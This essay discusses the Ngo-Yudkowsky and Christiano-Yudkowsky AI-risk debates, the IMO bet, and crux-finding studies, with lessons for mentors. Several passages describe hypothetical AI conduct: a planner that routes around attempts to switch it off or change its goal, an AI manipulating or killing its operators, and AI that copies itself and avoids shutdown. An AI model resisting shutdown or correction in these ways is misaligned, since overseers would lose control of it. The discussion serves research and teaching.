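Ngo and Yudkowsky spent most of 8 September discussing what Yudkowsky calls consequentialism, a way of choosing actions by searching through the possibilities, predicting where each one leads and selecting those whose outcomes score well. In ethics, the word means the view that the rightness of an action depends on its results.

Soares's notes give the clearest version of the argument. Saving the world would take a long series of clever actions, and things would go wrong along the way. A plan that works anyway must include ways to notice obstacles and get round them. Soares compared it to a laser that has to hit a small, distant target, refocusing when there is fog and redirecting itself when there are mirrors. Attempts to switch the AI off are like the fog, and attempts to change its goal are like the mirrors, so the designers want a plan that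 overcomes every kind of interference except their own.

Yudkowsky also claimed that hard problems contain many subproblems, all of which one general ability can solve. He expected training to produce that ability before it produced a separate trick for each subproblem.

He meant this as a claim about what happens by default. With a textbook from a hundred years in the future, he said, people could build almost any kind of mind, even a superintelligence that believes 2 + 2 = 5. But he didn't think anyone would work out the safe methods before the easy, dangerous ones became available.

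Ngo's best attempt to break the argument was an AI that plans only for hypothetical situations. Given a situation and a goal, it describes a plan that would get from one to the other. It does consequentialist reasoning, but it isn't trying to make anything happen. Yudkowsky agreed that this was a coherent design and could be somewhat safer, if training could produce it. However, if someone enters the real world as the hypothetical situation, the same system becomes the dangerous planner without any internal change. He compared a non-consequentialist planner to "nonwet water", because a plan is by definition a route to some outcome. Soares pointed out that listeners would still see a difference between describing a plan and carrying it out. Yudkowsky accepted the difference but thought it amounted to one extra line of code.

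Ngo then asked whether training could at least get an AI to spend 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out its plan. Yudkowsky replied that an AI designing nanomachines would be lethal if it spent even 1% of its time on how to kill its operators.

The argument is persuasive about very ambitious plans, because anything that can overcome determined opposition it didn't foresee can probably overcome its makers too. It is weaker on how ambitious the plan has to be, and on whether an AI that knows only one narrow subject would ever think of people as obstacles. Yudkowsky took this second possibility seriously. He thought one of the more plausible miracles was an AI that designed nanomachines much as beavers build dams, without any general ability to learn engineering.

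Ngo asked what makes designing nanomachines so different from predicting how proteins fold, which DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had already done without endangering anyone. Yudkowsky said a few minutes later that this might be a crux for him. If the two tasks weren't different in kind, people could perhaps use a successor to AlphaFold to build the machines safely. This was probably the best candidate for a double-crux in the exchange, because it was concrete, chemists and engineers would have had something to say about it, and the answer mattered to both men. But it was nearly 11:30 p.m. for Ngo, who had already proposed a couple of other topics before wrapping up, and he went on to those. Soares was watching for misunderstandings, and did it well, but nobody was writing down the cruxes. Moderators could usefully watch for promising cruxes that are about to be dropped.

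### Guessing the answer first

Yudkowsky sometimes asked Ngo to predict what he was about to say. Nanda recommends this exercise for the learner's benefit, but here Yudkowsky also learned from it what Ngo had understood.

On the first day, Yudkowsky asked Ngo to guess why he might consider scientific problems much thornier than theorems. Ngo guessed first that people have to understand and judge a scientific answer, whereas a machine can check a proof, and then that science needs a lot of knowledge about the real world. Yudkowsky accepted both, though he preferred to phrase the second as the need to form hypotheses about the real world. He then added a reason Ngo hadn't mentioned, which was the closest of the three to his main worry. Scientists design experiments, which means searching for actions that will have particular effects, and that is already planning.

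The other attempt was more revealing. Ngo had asked why a planning system couldn't be as unconcerned with consequences as the visual cortex, the part of the brain that recognises objects. Yudkowsky asked what reply he expected. Ngo predicted the argument that if people train an AI by approving its plans, it may learn to produce plans that win approval instead of good plans. This is a respectable argument that many alignment researchers would make. Yudkowsky told him to suppose that problem was solved. He was worried about the task itself, because the AI would still be producing plans that steer the world towards some outcome, however it was trained.

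If Yudkowsky had simply explained himself and Ngo had nodded, neither would have found this out. The exercise takes a minute or two, and a mentor can use it in any meeting. It is less comfortable for the student, who has to guess in front of someone who knows the answer. In these conversations, only Ngo had to guess. At the end of that day, Soares hoped that Yudkowsky would come to understand one of Ngo's criticisms well enough to paraphrase it to Ngo's satisfaction, but the next conversation began without that paraphrase.

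### Homework that nobody could set

Yudkowsky thought the underlying problem was that Ngo hadn't worked through enough examples. He retold the physicist Richard Feynman's story about students in Brazil who could recite a rule about light reflecting from "a medium with an index" but didn't realise it applied to sunlight on the sea outside. Yudkowsky wanted people to look at a cat, a company or a proof and see consequentialism in it. Instead, he said, when he talked someone out of one perpetual motion machine, they would go away and design a more complicated one.

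Yudkowsky had learned from examples himself. He had known about human intelligence and natural selection for some time, but he understood the general idea only when he wrote a story about time travel, in which events had to arrange themselves so that the past and future agreed. The story involved a search for a particular result without any mind doing the searching. He couldn't turn this into exercises for other people. The closest he came was suggesting that they try to design an AI that lets people press its off switch but has no incentive to make them press it, and see each design fail.

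Ngo offered to stop being sceptical for a while and just learn. He asked Yudkowsky to explain how the belief had developed from earlier ones, and then to describe the closest thing to real consequentialism in humans. He also mentioned a blog post that recommended explaining one idea from as many angles as possible. Soares eventually suggested that they continue the debate and mention the teaching problem whenever it came up.

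The example of a cat catching a mouse worked best. Ngo asked whether animals search for good outcomes too, and Yudkowsky said that a cat has to find movements that end with the mouse caught. Yudkowsky noticed himself wondering how anyone could look at a cat and not see this. Ngo replied that he certainly saw something, but didn't know whether it was what Yudkowsky saw. He guessed that the cat's consequentialism happened somewhere between the visual cortex, which recognises the mouse, and the motor cortex, which controls the pounce.

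Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong place to look. When a cat misses a mouse, small adjustments happen all over its brain, and next time the adjusted parts respond without any of them having to search at that moment. The parts work together because past successes and failures shaped them all towards catching mice. Ngo found this interesting and put it in his summary.

Ngo seems to have learned more from about 25 minutes of discussing the cat than from several hours of general statements. It probably helped that both of them could check claims against a familiar animal. Ngo led most of the discussion by proposing a location and letting Yudkowsky say what was wrong with it. A student can do the same with almost any intuition a mentor can't define.

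Appeals to homework are risky, though, because a mentor who is wrong can say "You would agree if you had done the exercises" as sincerely as one who is right. When Ngo suggested on 8 September that Yudkowsky relied too much on one very abstract idea, Yudkowsky replied that this might be what failing to grasp an abstraction feels like from the inside. On 14 September he went further and said that if someone told him he would change his mind after doing some homework, he would save time and change it straight away. That amounts to recommending deference, and Ngo didn't take it up.

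### Answering somebody who isn't there

In November 2021, before the transcripts came out, Yudkowsky added a note about the format. He had arrived with theories about where people usually get stuck, and Ngo with questions. On rereading, Yudkowsky thought his early replies looked evasive. He suggested that it would have looked better if both had first stated their positions, or if he had just answered Ngo's questions.

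The problem appeared in the first few minutes. Ngo asked what kinds of AI Yudkowsky had in mind when he called alignment difficult. Yudkowsky began with his model of "the Other Person", who thinks a particular method will work and hasn't noticed that one step of it is very hard. Ngo had to explain that he had no particular method in mind. Experienced mentors are probably especially prone to responding to views the other person hasn't expressed, since they have heard most beginners' mistakes and often guess correctly.

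Ngo's summaries contained a related mistake. He wrote that Yudkowsky saw consequentialism as "the core concept" people have trouble with, and Yudkowsky changed "the" to "a". Yudkowsky considered it a fairly obvious background fact and discussed it at length only because people kept disputing it. He was puzzled that Ngo so often presented whatever Yudkowsky had talked about as the key to his view. He suggested, admitting that this was uncharitable, that doing so makes the other side look like eccentrics obsessed with one odd idea, and lets a person attribute a lasting disagreement to the other side's fixation instead of asking what they have missed. Ngo's simpler explanation was that Yudkowsky had described the time-travel story as the moment when everything clicked, and that consequentialism had kept coming up.

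Yudkowsky's point applies to mentoring generally, though Ngo's reading was natural. People spend the most time explaining whatever their listener doubts, so a mentor's longest explanation may only reflect the student's objections, rather than the mentor's most fundamental reason.

Other corrections were about certainty. Ngo had written that alignment techniques "will not be good enough", which Yudkowsky called lying down to die. They agreed to say instead that the techniques would be very far from adequate "on our current trajectory". Soares thought both men had a point, and suggested that Ngo repeat such corrections in his own words while Yudkowsky acknowledged that "you can't" was fair shorthand for "you can't by default, and there isn't time to learn how".

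The same thing happened when Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, drafted an account of the debate for a newsletter. *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* records their discussion of the draft's opening, which described Yudkowsky's "main argument". Yudkowsky objected that he had tailored his answers to Ngo and would have emphasised other things for someone else. Shah asked in return whether refuting this argument would change Yudkowsky's overall view a lot or hardly at all. This question about cruxes would have been worth asking at the start of the debate. The Alignment Newsletter (2022) used the phrase "His argument in this dialogue" instead of "main argument".

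### From AI to what counts as evidence

When Ngo and Yudkowsky met again on 14 September, they discussed Ngo's complaint about abstract ideas. In 2008 Yudkowsky had debated the economist Robin Hanson about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI redesigns itself to be smarter, then uses its new intelligence to do so again. Ngo thought Yudkowsky had trusted this idea too much and so missed how far AI could get without it. He suspected Yudkowsky was now making the same mistake with consequentialism.

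Yudkowsky agreed that he had missed something but drew a different lesson. He still believed what he had said about self-improvement, but thought his mistake was to concentrate on an exciting later stage when a duller route, using far more computing power, came first. He partly blamed the 2008 audience, whose agreement with Hanson had tempted him to think about how to persuade them instead of how reality might surprise everyone. Ngo answered that the 2008 argument had needed an unstated premise, that nothing else would make self-improvement less relevant, and that the argument was wrong with that premise included. In the fuller copy of the log, which shows the messages that Ngo and Yudkowsky quote when answering each other, Yudkowsky replied "Sure" and advised saying such premises out loud.

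They also found that they had been using the word "miracle" differently. Yudkowsky had said that people should prepare for one, but Ngo hadn't read this as practical advice because he took a miracle to be an event of negligible probability. Yudkowsky meant an event that his model of the world didn't predict. He reluctantly put the chance of a miracle saving the world at below 10%, largely because people were badly prepared to use one. Ngo then wrote that he was much less confident about how far they disagreed, at least about how AI would think.

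Ngo and Yudkowsky then discussed expected utility. An agent that chooses by expected utility multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each action, and takes the action with the highest total. Yudkowsky gave an example of what goes wrong otherwise. Someone trades five apples for an item on Monday, trades it for two oranges on Tuesday, and then swaps the oranges for four apples, losing an apple and gaining nothing. Training that penalizes this kind of waste should push an AI towards consistent preferences, which make it better at getting whatever it prefers.

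Ngo asked what the theory had successfully predicted. He argued that if it was deep enough to support confident claims about future AI, it should already have yielded some insight that people could check. Yudkowsky said it predicts that people want some things more than others, think some events more likely than others, and act on both. Ngo replied that everyone already knew this, and that clever people have often overrated theories that fit old data well. Yudkowsky compared this to dismissing evolutionary psychology because its most obvious prediction, that people enjoy sex, is common sense. He added that natural selection and humans were the only two examples of general intelligence to learn from, and that anyone who refused to reason from them would end up using some other theory without admitting it.

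After nearly an hour, Soares said they seemed to be going in a circle and suggested that each paraphrase the other. Yudkowsky said he would have more trouble than usual because he found "epistemic helplessness" painful to type. Ngo said he was against humble ignorance too, so Yudkowsky had been unable to restate Ngo's view for the second time. This time he seems to have been arguing with a type of person he often met in effective altruism.

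Ngo and Yudkowsky did better in writing, in comments they exchanged after the transcript came out, which Shah and Yudkowsky's log reproduces. Yudkowsky distinguished Newton's theory of gravity, which can be confirmed by a surprising prediction such as the existence of Neptune, from probability theory, which is more like a tool for organising what people know. He said it makes no sense to demand such predictions from a tool, and that the right question is how anyone knows that a particular thing in the world behaves like the abstraction. Ngo said he first wanted to know whether the abstraction was clear enough to predict anything at all. He would have preferred a full explanation, but since Yudkowsky had found that so difficult, he would settle for surprising predictions, which would help him tell a precise idea from a suggestive metaphor.

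Ngo's demand was fair, since someone in his position, who can't inspect an idea, needs some other reason to believe it and without one can only defer. But a list of past successes wouldn't have settled the dispute about AI. Expected utility could be useful to economists and engineers and still be a poor description of what training produces. Yudkowsky's question about how closely real systems fit the abstraction was better, and it is a pity it came up in the comments instead of at the start of the session.

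### The last hour

Ngo suspected they were getting diminishing returns from the format. Yudkowsky thought they might just need someone, possibly Soares, to do the thankless job of shutting down every digression into abstractions and method. They moved on to governments and again started with general lessons. When Ngo offered a hopeful reading of how countries had responded to covid, Yudkowsky said it wasn't sane. Soares warned him about personal attacks, and Ngo explained that he was only showing how selectively pessimistic Yudkowsky's own reading was.

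Ngo then asked Yudkowsky what was the most impressive technology he expected to see on the market before AGI killed everyone. Yudkowsky suggested online companions that could hold very humanlike conversations. Ngo had expected him to name something more advanced. Yudkowsky also said that he expected everyone to be dead before companies commercialised self-driving cars. In November he softened this to a very tentative guess. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, so the original forecast was wrong, though little of his case depended on it.

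When asked for something AI couldn't do without the world ending, Yudkowsky described making two strawberries identical down to their cells and putting them on a plate. He thought this would require inventing a branch of engineering without being able to practise on simulations that take little compute. Ngo called that a reasonable bar.

These examples let Soares state the disagreement in a couple of sentences. Yudkowsky didn't expect a long period in which AI was much more capable than the pattern-memorisers of 2021 but not yet a dangerous planner. Much of Ngo's hope rested on such a period, when researchers could practise alignment on real systems and perhaps use them to save the world. Ngo agreed that the crux depended, to a surprising extent, on how fast AI would move from useful to overwhelming. They reached this point after some ten hours of mostly abstract questions and about forty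 minutes of concrete ones. Yudkowsky said at the end that people often learn more about the abstract by talking about the concrete, and was surprised at how badly he had followed his own advice.

### What the participants made of it

Soares was pleased with the first two days, which went slightly better than expected. He wanted a "before and after" from Ngo, showing how his model of Yudkowsky's views had changed since the start. This would have been the most direct measure of what Ngo had learned from the conversations.

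On 14 September, Ngo briefly described where the discussion had left him. He said he had a reasonable outline of Yudkowsky's views and hadn't changed his mind much, though he expected to shift somewhat after thinking them over. He proposed that they both write longer essays. They were still facing the same difficulty in a later log, where Ngo asked how they should proceed if Yudkowsky thought it would be a mistake to explain his model directly, and asked again about predictions made in advance.

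Shah wished the debate had focused on whether limited AI could do better alignment research than humans, which looked like a major crux. Ngo had named this crux sixteen minutes into the first session.

In the closing discussion on LessWrong, one reader felt that Yudkowsky spoke from a single connected picture of the world, while his opponents tended to offer possibilities that merely weren't absurd. Christiano disagreed with this description of the opponents. He said that his own picture covered many possible futures, with a probability for each, and that much of the apparent difference was in communication style.

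Ngo concluded that further debate wasn't the best way to engage with Yudkowsky's worldview, because they would keep running into their different attitudes to abstract ideas. He thought it would be more productive to inhabit the view deeply enough to rederive its conclusions, and then look for new explanations that might lead to clearer cruxes. This is much harder for a learner than deferring, since they have to rebuild the reasons for themselves. It could take months, and after thinking like Yudkowsky for that long, they may find it hard to recover their independent impression.

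Even a successful attempt might not settle who was right. Ngo had already said in a November comment that he could probably come up with an analogy about as good as Soares's laser. He still couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky found the idea more compelling than he did because Yudkowsky understood it better or because Yudkowsky trusted abstractions more.

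## Two tests of whether finding cruxes settles disputes about AI

Ngo had asked Yudkowsky for checkable predictions and got few. Paul Christiano, who had founded ARC earlier that year, pressed harder for them. He was senior enough in the field to argue with Yudkowsky more or less as an equal, and after two months they had one prediction on which they clearly differed. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute took a more systematic approach. It paid 22 people to spend eight weeks looking for cruxes about AI risk, then measured how useful the cruxes were.

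### Gradual or sudden

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from useful to overwhelmingly powerful. MIRI labels Christiano's view "soft takeoff". He thought GPT-3 was already essentially the right kind of technology, and that companies would scale it up over the coming decades with steadily growing effects. Yudkowsky expected a "hard takeoff". He thought nobody yet knew how to build AGI or how far off it was, and that once somebody worked out how to build it, AI would very quickly become able to save or destroy the world.

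In *Christiano, Cotra, and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, the log of their September 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky compared AGI to the Wright brothers' aeroplane, which one day flew when nothing before it had. He doubted that anyone at the time could have predicted this from trends in transport, even if historians can fit it into a grand story afterwards. Ajeya Cotra, another researcher, answered on Christiano's behalf that the first flight had little effect on the travel industry. Christiano expects smooth progress in whatever large numbers of people are trying hard to improve, such as the cost of travelling a mile. The height of the first flight could jump because almost nobody was working on it. On this view, AI has already had its equivalent of the first flight, and the immediate effect was small.

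Carl Shulman added that thousands or millions of people contribute to technology, so individual breakthroughs tend to average out. He said it would be a "separate, additional miracle" if one algorithm caused an unprecedented leap just as AI began to speed up its own development.

### Looking for something to bet on

Yudkowsky's suggestions that reality kept surprising people like Christiano frustrated Christiano, who offered to bet on whatever Yudkowsky liked. But each thought the present world fitted his own view. Yudkowsky imagined pointing to a trend, such as AI taking less and less time to go from human to superhuman level at a task. Christiano would happily bet on the trend continuing, Yudkowsky would protest that it was *his* trend, and there would be no bet. Both would end up copying superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

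Cotra suggested betting on how many of a set of benchmarks would rise above their trend. Yudkowsky agreed in principle but doubted they could settle the terms. He said that once a benchmark exists, developers aim at it, so the score stays on trend but becomes a worse measure of what people cared about.

He thought it was too early to bet and proposed working backwards from the different outcomes they expected. Each would name events that would make him worry that the other was right. Yudkowsky named a $10 trillion training run and fairly good programmers earning $20 million a year, both of which sounded to him like the future Christiano expected. When he listed similar examples months later, Christiano replied that he had never expected many programmers to earn even $10 million, and didn't expect anyone to spend $10 trillion on one model until people had already faced the alignment problem.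 The exercise revealed a misunderstanding, but it took months.

They came closer to a crux when Christiano said he would be surprised if a clever new idea helped more than quadrupling computing power. He conceded that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, had exceeded this threshold in translation, by a factor of roughly 100 for English to German and 10 for English to French. He didn't expect gains that large to continue as fields grew more crowded, while Yudkowsky did. Their disagreement mattered to both theories and could in principle be measured. But they still had to decide what counts as a small amount of work if a hundred start-ups each try a different idea and one succeeds.

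Yudkowsky also raised the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that a machine would prove it before the world economy was growing by a sustained 7% a year. Yudkowsky put the chance of a proof before the end of the world at perhaps 65% if AGI was a long way off, and 40% if it was about five years away. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved it that November, in 17 million lines of computer-checked code. World growth was still far below 7%. The result favours Yudkowsky only weakly, because even his higher estimate is only about twice Christiano's, and the two men were describing slightly different events. Christiano also said later in the same log that a proof wouldn't surprise him much.

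### The Olympiad prediction

They finally settled on a prediction about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school pupils with six very hard problems. Christiano first put the chance of an AI winning gold by 2024 at around 1%, and soon said less than 4% by the end of 2025. When somebody mentioned that users of a forecasting site put the chance at about 8%, Yudkowsky said his own probability was at least double that. Christiano then went through ten past IMO papers, found that four correct answers had been enough for gold more often than he remembered, and raised his estimate to 8%.

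Christiano (2022) recorded the result in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Christiano gave a probability below 8%, and Yudkowsky one above 16%, that in at least one year from 2022 to 2025 an AI built before the IMO would be able to win gold under the time limits of an existing challenge for AI developers. Christiano later treated Yudkowsky's figure as exactly 16%. Christiano separately gave less than 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem in any of those years.

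Yudkowsky and Christiano had been careless about the bet's deadline, since Yudkowsky had written about the capability existing by the end of 2025. On the page of a prediction market about the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano asked for the stricter reading, which required the AI to be built before the contest.

The difference turned out not to matter. In July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, all but the hardest. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) describes this as just enough for gold. Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (2025) quotes an OpenAI researcher saying that the company's model was tested in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access. Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won.

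### How far the result should move anyone

Take a neutral reader who gives the two views equal weight, so the odds between them are 1 to 1. Bayes' rule says to multiply the odds by the ratio of the probabilities that each side gave to what happened:

odds for Yudkowsky = 1 × 0.16 / 0.08 = 2

The reader's credence in Yudkowsky's view rises from 50% to 67%. If no AI had won gold, the likelihood ratio would have been 0.84 / 0.92, or 0.91, and the reader's credence would have fallen to 48%. Christiano said Yudkowsky would gain one bit of credit if Yudkowsky won, while he himself would gain an eighth of a bit if Yudkowsky lost.

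This calculation assumes that the two numbers followed from the two theories of takeoff, and they mostly didn't. A reader of Christiano's post thought a ratio of 1.05 was more sensible than 2, since neither man had put much work into the question. Christiano largely agreed and moved the ratio of 2 to a footnote. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the numbers came from the theories, and that otherwise they were hunches about competition mathematics, in which case both theories would have given gold a probability of about 12%. The probability of gold is then 0.25 × 0.16 + 0.75 × 0.12 = 0.13 on Yudkowsky's view and 0.11 on Christiano's. The ratio falls to 1.18, and someone who gave Yudkowsky's view a 50% chance of being right moves to 54%.

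Christiano had said in advance that a gold would move him from 30% to 50% on hard takeoff, which slightly more than doubles the odds. That is hard to reconcile with the rest of his post, where he explained that theorem-proving had attracted little investment and had almost no trend to extrapolate. A surprise in that field would therefore be weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields.

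AI reached silver-medal standard in 2024 and gold a year later, and Epoch AI found that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve. Gold came early, as Yudkowsky had thought more likely, but progress toward it looks fairly gradual. People could also expect an early gold without sharing Yudkowsky's theory. One commenter on the post put the chance at 30%, and another thought most people working in deep learning would put it above 16%. A shift from 50% to about 55% therefore seems generous.

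Christiano and Yudkowsky found a claim they disagreed about, but it was barely a crux for either of them. They chose it because they could state it precisely and it would resolve soon. When the result came in, one reader admitted they had "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were".

### Eight weeks of organised disagreement

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a large tournament on existential risk in 2022. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. (Both groups expected an AI to win gold at the Olympiad later than it did. Experts forecast 2030 and superforecasters 2035.) Neither group persuaded the other much. Critics said that the participants hadn't engaged enough or hadn't heard the best arguments, so the institute tried again with fewer people and more time.

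*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes this second attempt as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together, try to describe each other's views fairly and agree beforehand what evidence would change their minds. Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters and two domain experts. The other eleven were worried about AI and came mostly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the study, and the wider effective altruism community.

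From April to May 2023, the median sceptic spent 80 hours taking part and the median worried participant spent 31. Participants argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a call with somebody from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas. The staff turned 33 of the best into questions that participants spent about ten minutes each forecasting, and picked four for forecasts that took about an hour each.

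| Median forecast | Sceptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people at over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
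| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

"Existential catastrophe" here means extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts, and three of those six attributed this to how politicians and the public had reacted to AI that spring, just after OpenAI released GPT-4. So some of the small convergence came from the news.

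### What a crux is worth

Rosenberg and colleagues scored each candidate crux in two ways. The first, value of information, is how much a person expects the answer to change their own belief, in either direction. In one of their examples, a person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% gives the crux event a 20% chance. Their estimate would fall to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. The weighted average, 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7, must equal the current 25%, because a person who expects to become more worried should already be more worried.

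To see how much this person would learn, it helps to measure uncertainty in bits. A credence p carries

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of uncertainty, which is 1 for a fair coin and 0.81 at 25%. After hearing the answer, this person would have 0.34 bits left if the event happened and 0.88 if it didn't, or 0.77 on average. The crux removes about 0.04 bits. An oracle who revealed whether AI will cause a catastrophe would remove all 0.81, so the crux is about 5% as informative as the oracle. At least half the participants on each side had a question that scored 5 to 10% or better.

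The value of discrimination is the gap between two people today minus the average gap they can expect after learning the crux's answer. The best short-term crux was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The answer would narrow a typical pair's gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48 on average, a reduction of 5.35%. The made-up crux in the honesty example closed about four-fifths of the gap.

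The low scores have a mathematical explanation. Suppose two people give the crux event the same probability. Each person's average future credence equals their present one, so the average future difference between them equals the present difference. They can't expect the answer to bring them closer, even if it would change both their minds a lot. A crux can be expected to narrow the gap only if they also disagree about the crux, so that the answer will surprise at least one of them. In the earlier tournament, experts and superforecasters often agreed about the near future of AI but still disagreed about extinction, which left few near-term questions that could narrow the gap much.

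The sceptics also couldn't have expected their estimates to change much. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of ever reaching 1%, because a one-in-ten chance of reaching 1% already averages out to 0.1%.

Unlike the ordinary idea of a crux, these scores account for how likely the belief is to change. Rosenberg and colleagues use the term "red flags" for events that would change someone's mind a lot but probably won't happen. A double-crux session can easily end on a red flag. Both people are satisfied that they have found what matters, but the event doesn't happen and their dispute remains unsettled.

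The two sides mostly had different cruxes. The most informative questions for the worried participants were about alignment research, and for the sceptics they were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Questions about economic effects, which people discuss a great deal, scored poorly. For both groups, one highly informative question was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because a peer's change of mind would signal surprising new information, but they couldn't rule out that participants would simply defer to their peers.

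### Agreement and understanding

*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), the version published in *Risk Analysis*, has "the limits of adversarial collaboration" in its subtitle, where the original report had "potential and pitfalls". The change could give the impression that cruxes barely help.

But the 5% applies only to single questions that resolve by 2030, about a catastrophe that could come as late as 2100, and nobody estimated what several answers together would do. It also relies on people's guesses about how they would react, which may be inaccurate. The sceptics had already taken part in one tournament without becoming worried, so they were unusually hard to persuade. Every participant looked for cruxes, so the study can't show whether ordinary discussion would have done better or worse.

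The usual reply is that people can understand each other better without agreeing. At the end of the study, participants listed the best arguments on both sides, and the two groups' lists matched well. For example, worried participants knew that sceptics thought it would be very hard for AI to kill everyone, and sceptics knew that worried participants thought alignment was an unsolved technical problem. However, they didn't do this exercise at the beginning, so they may have understood each other all along. Some participants also complained that the other side still misunderstood them.

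The later rows of the table are better evidence that the project was useful, because nobody would have guessed them from the 0.1% and the 25% alone. Both groups expect very powerful AI this century, and their estimates of the chance that something goes badly wrong over a thousand years are not far apart, but they disagree about timing by about four centuries. The sceptics also tend to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrust arguments with many theoretical steps. Ngo and Yudkowsky had run into a similar disagreement about abstract arguments.

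Scientists in other fields report something similar. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed researchers who had worked with an opponent. About 34% reported that somebody had changed their beliefs, 24% that nobody had, and 41% that it was complicated, often because they had learned when each theory holds. Unlike people arguing about the year 2100, though, those researchers could run experiments together.

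Near-term results also don't necessarily show who was right. According to a page in the You On AI Field Guide, a September 2025 follow-up to the 2022 tournament found that both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had assigned a probability of only 9.7% to the benchmark results that occurred. If both sides miss in the same direction, each can blame the surprise on something other than its view of the risk.

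### Whether to reopen an old argument

By late 2021 Christiano had doubts about continuing. He felt he mostly knew Yudkowsky's position, found progress incredibly slow, and thought they should perhaps agree to disagree. The case for stopping is fairly strong. Experts who have argued for years have already heard each other's best points and will probably change their views only a little. They could spend the time on research that may be worth doing whoever is right.

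Christiano persisted because he wanted predictions on record, so that in five years they could have a better discussion than each saying that hindsight supported him. Yudkowsky thought even rough pictures of the next five years were much better than none. A failed search for a bet can also be informative. Christiano pointed out that if they really agreed about everything observable, that was fine, but then Yudkowsky couldn't also claim that experience had refuted Christiano's way of reasoning.

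These answers work better for the audience than for the two experts. A newcomer hasn't heard the arguments fifty times, and has to take some view of takeoff to choose between a project that assumes years of practice on nearly dangerous systems and one that assumes no such period.

### What a mentor can expect

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on one disagreement, about eight times as long as some MATS fellows get alone with their mentor in a whole programme. A mentor who tries to settle whether takeoff will be gradual is therefore likely to fail, and should probably find out which of the student's choices depend on the answer instead. The two may agree on whether the student's project should go ahead if progress is gradual, which is a much smaller question.

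If the student and mentor look for a crux and give it the same probability, they can move on, because the answer won't bring them closer on average. They should also prefer questions where neither is nearly certain of the answer. If the student gives "yes" a 60% chance and the mentor gives it 30%, a yes doubles the odds in favour of the student's view, and a no multiplies the odds in favour of the mentor's view by 0.7 / 0.4, or 1.75. They learn something from either result, whereas the Olympiad bet could provide much evidence only if Yudkowsky won.

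Several small predictions are better than one big one. Christiano calculated that he could double his standing relative to Yudkowsky by winning eight independent bets on events to which he gave 4% and Yudkowsky gave 12%. A mentor and student could make eight predictions about a project in an afternoon and check them within the month. They should write a sentence of reasoning beside each so that they don't forget what it was about, as one reader did with the Olympiad bet.

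Finally, the forecasters had no power over one another's careers, and after eight weeks they had hardly changed their views. A student who adopts the mentor's view within an hour may have heard a good argument, since beginners hold their opinions more loosely and mentors usually know more. The student may also be deferring, which would look the same to the mentor. The mentor can ask which of the student's numbers changed and why, and a student who can only say that the total went down has probably deferred.

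## Later attempts to publish research dialogues

The MIRI transcripts let outsiders read arguments between experienced researchers, and two groups soon tried to produce more. Conjecture, an AI safety company, arranged a series of written discussions at the end of 2022. In October 2023, LessWrong gave all its users tools for holding written dialogues. Both produced some good conversations, but neither really caught on, and people now mostly rely on recorded interviews.

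### Conjecture's discussions

Miotti (2023) writes in *2022 Conjecture AI Discussions* that the goal was to bring out people's positions, find the cruxes and publish the debates whenever possible. Conjecture invited independent researchers and people from seven organisations, including OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. Each pair agreed on a topic beforehand, by default how hard alignment is, and typed to each other for about two hours in a private Slack channel. Where possible, a moderator helped them find cruxes and move on when they got stuck. Afterwards, participants could clarify what they had said, remove anything sensitive or veto publication. Conjecture included the veto for people at AI companies, who expected managers and communications teams to review anything they said in public.

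Most of the people Conjecture approached were keen, but many checked with their employers and then said they couldn't take part. Four discussions went ahead. After one, OpenAI strongly recommended that its employee not publish, so Conjecture didn't. Conjecture said another, with the independent researcher John Wentworth, would appear shortly, but it isn't in the series. The series contains the other two, one between Paul Christiano and Conjecture's Gabriel Alfour, and one between Rohin Shah of DeepMind and Conjecture's Connor Leahy.

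Employers were responsible for only some of the refusals. When a reader asked for details, Conjecture admitted that it had overgeneralised. People at Open Philanthropy, the FTX Future Fund and MIRI hadn't been interested at the time, while people at Anthropic had said that their company was very strict about public communications. Shah added that he didn't expect heavy scrutiny from DeepMind, and that his transcript was late because Conjecture hadn't finished cleaning it up. That leaves OpenAI and Anthropic as the clear cases of employers' caution, but outsiders would especially like to know what researchers at those two companies think.

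Conjecture also thought its status in the field was too low for the project to attract enough interest, and encouraged someone with higher status to try. A better-known host might have recruited more people, but it probably wouldn't have changed OpenAI's advice to its employee.

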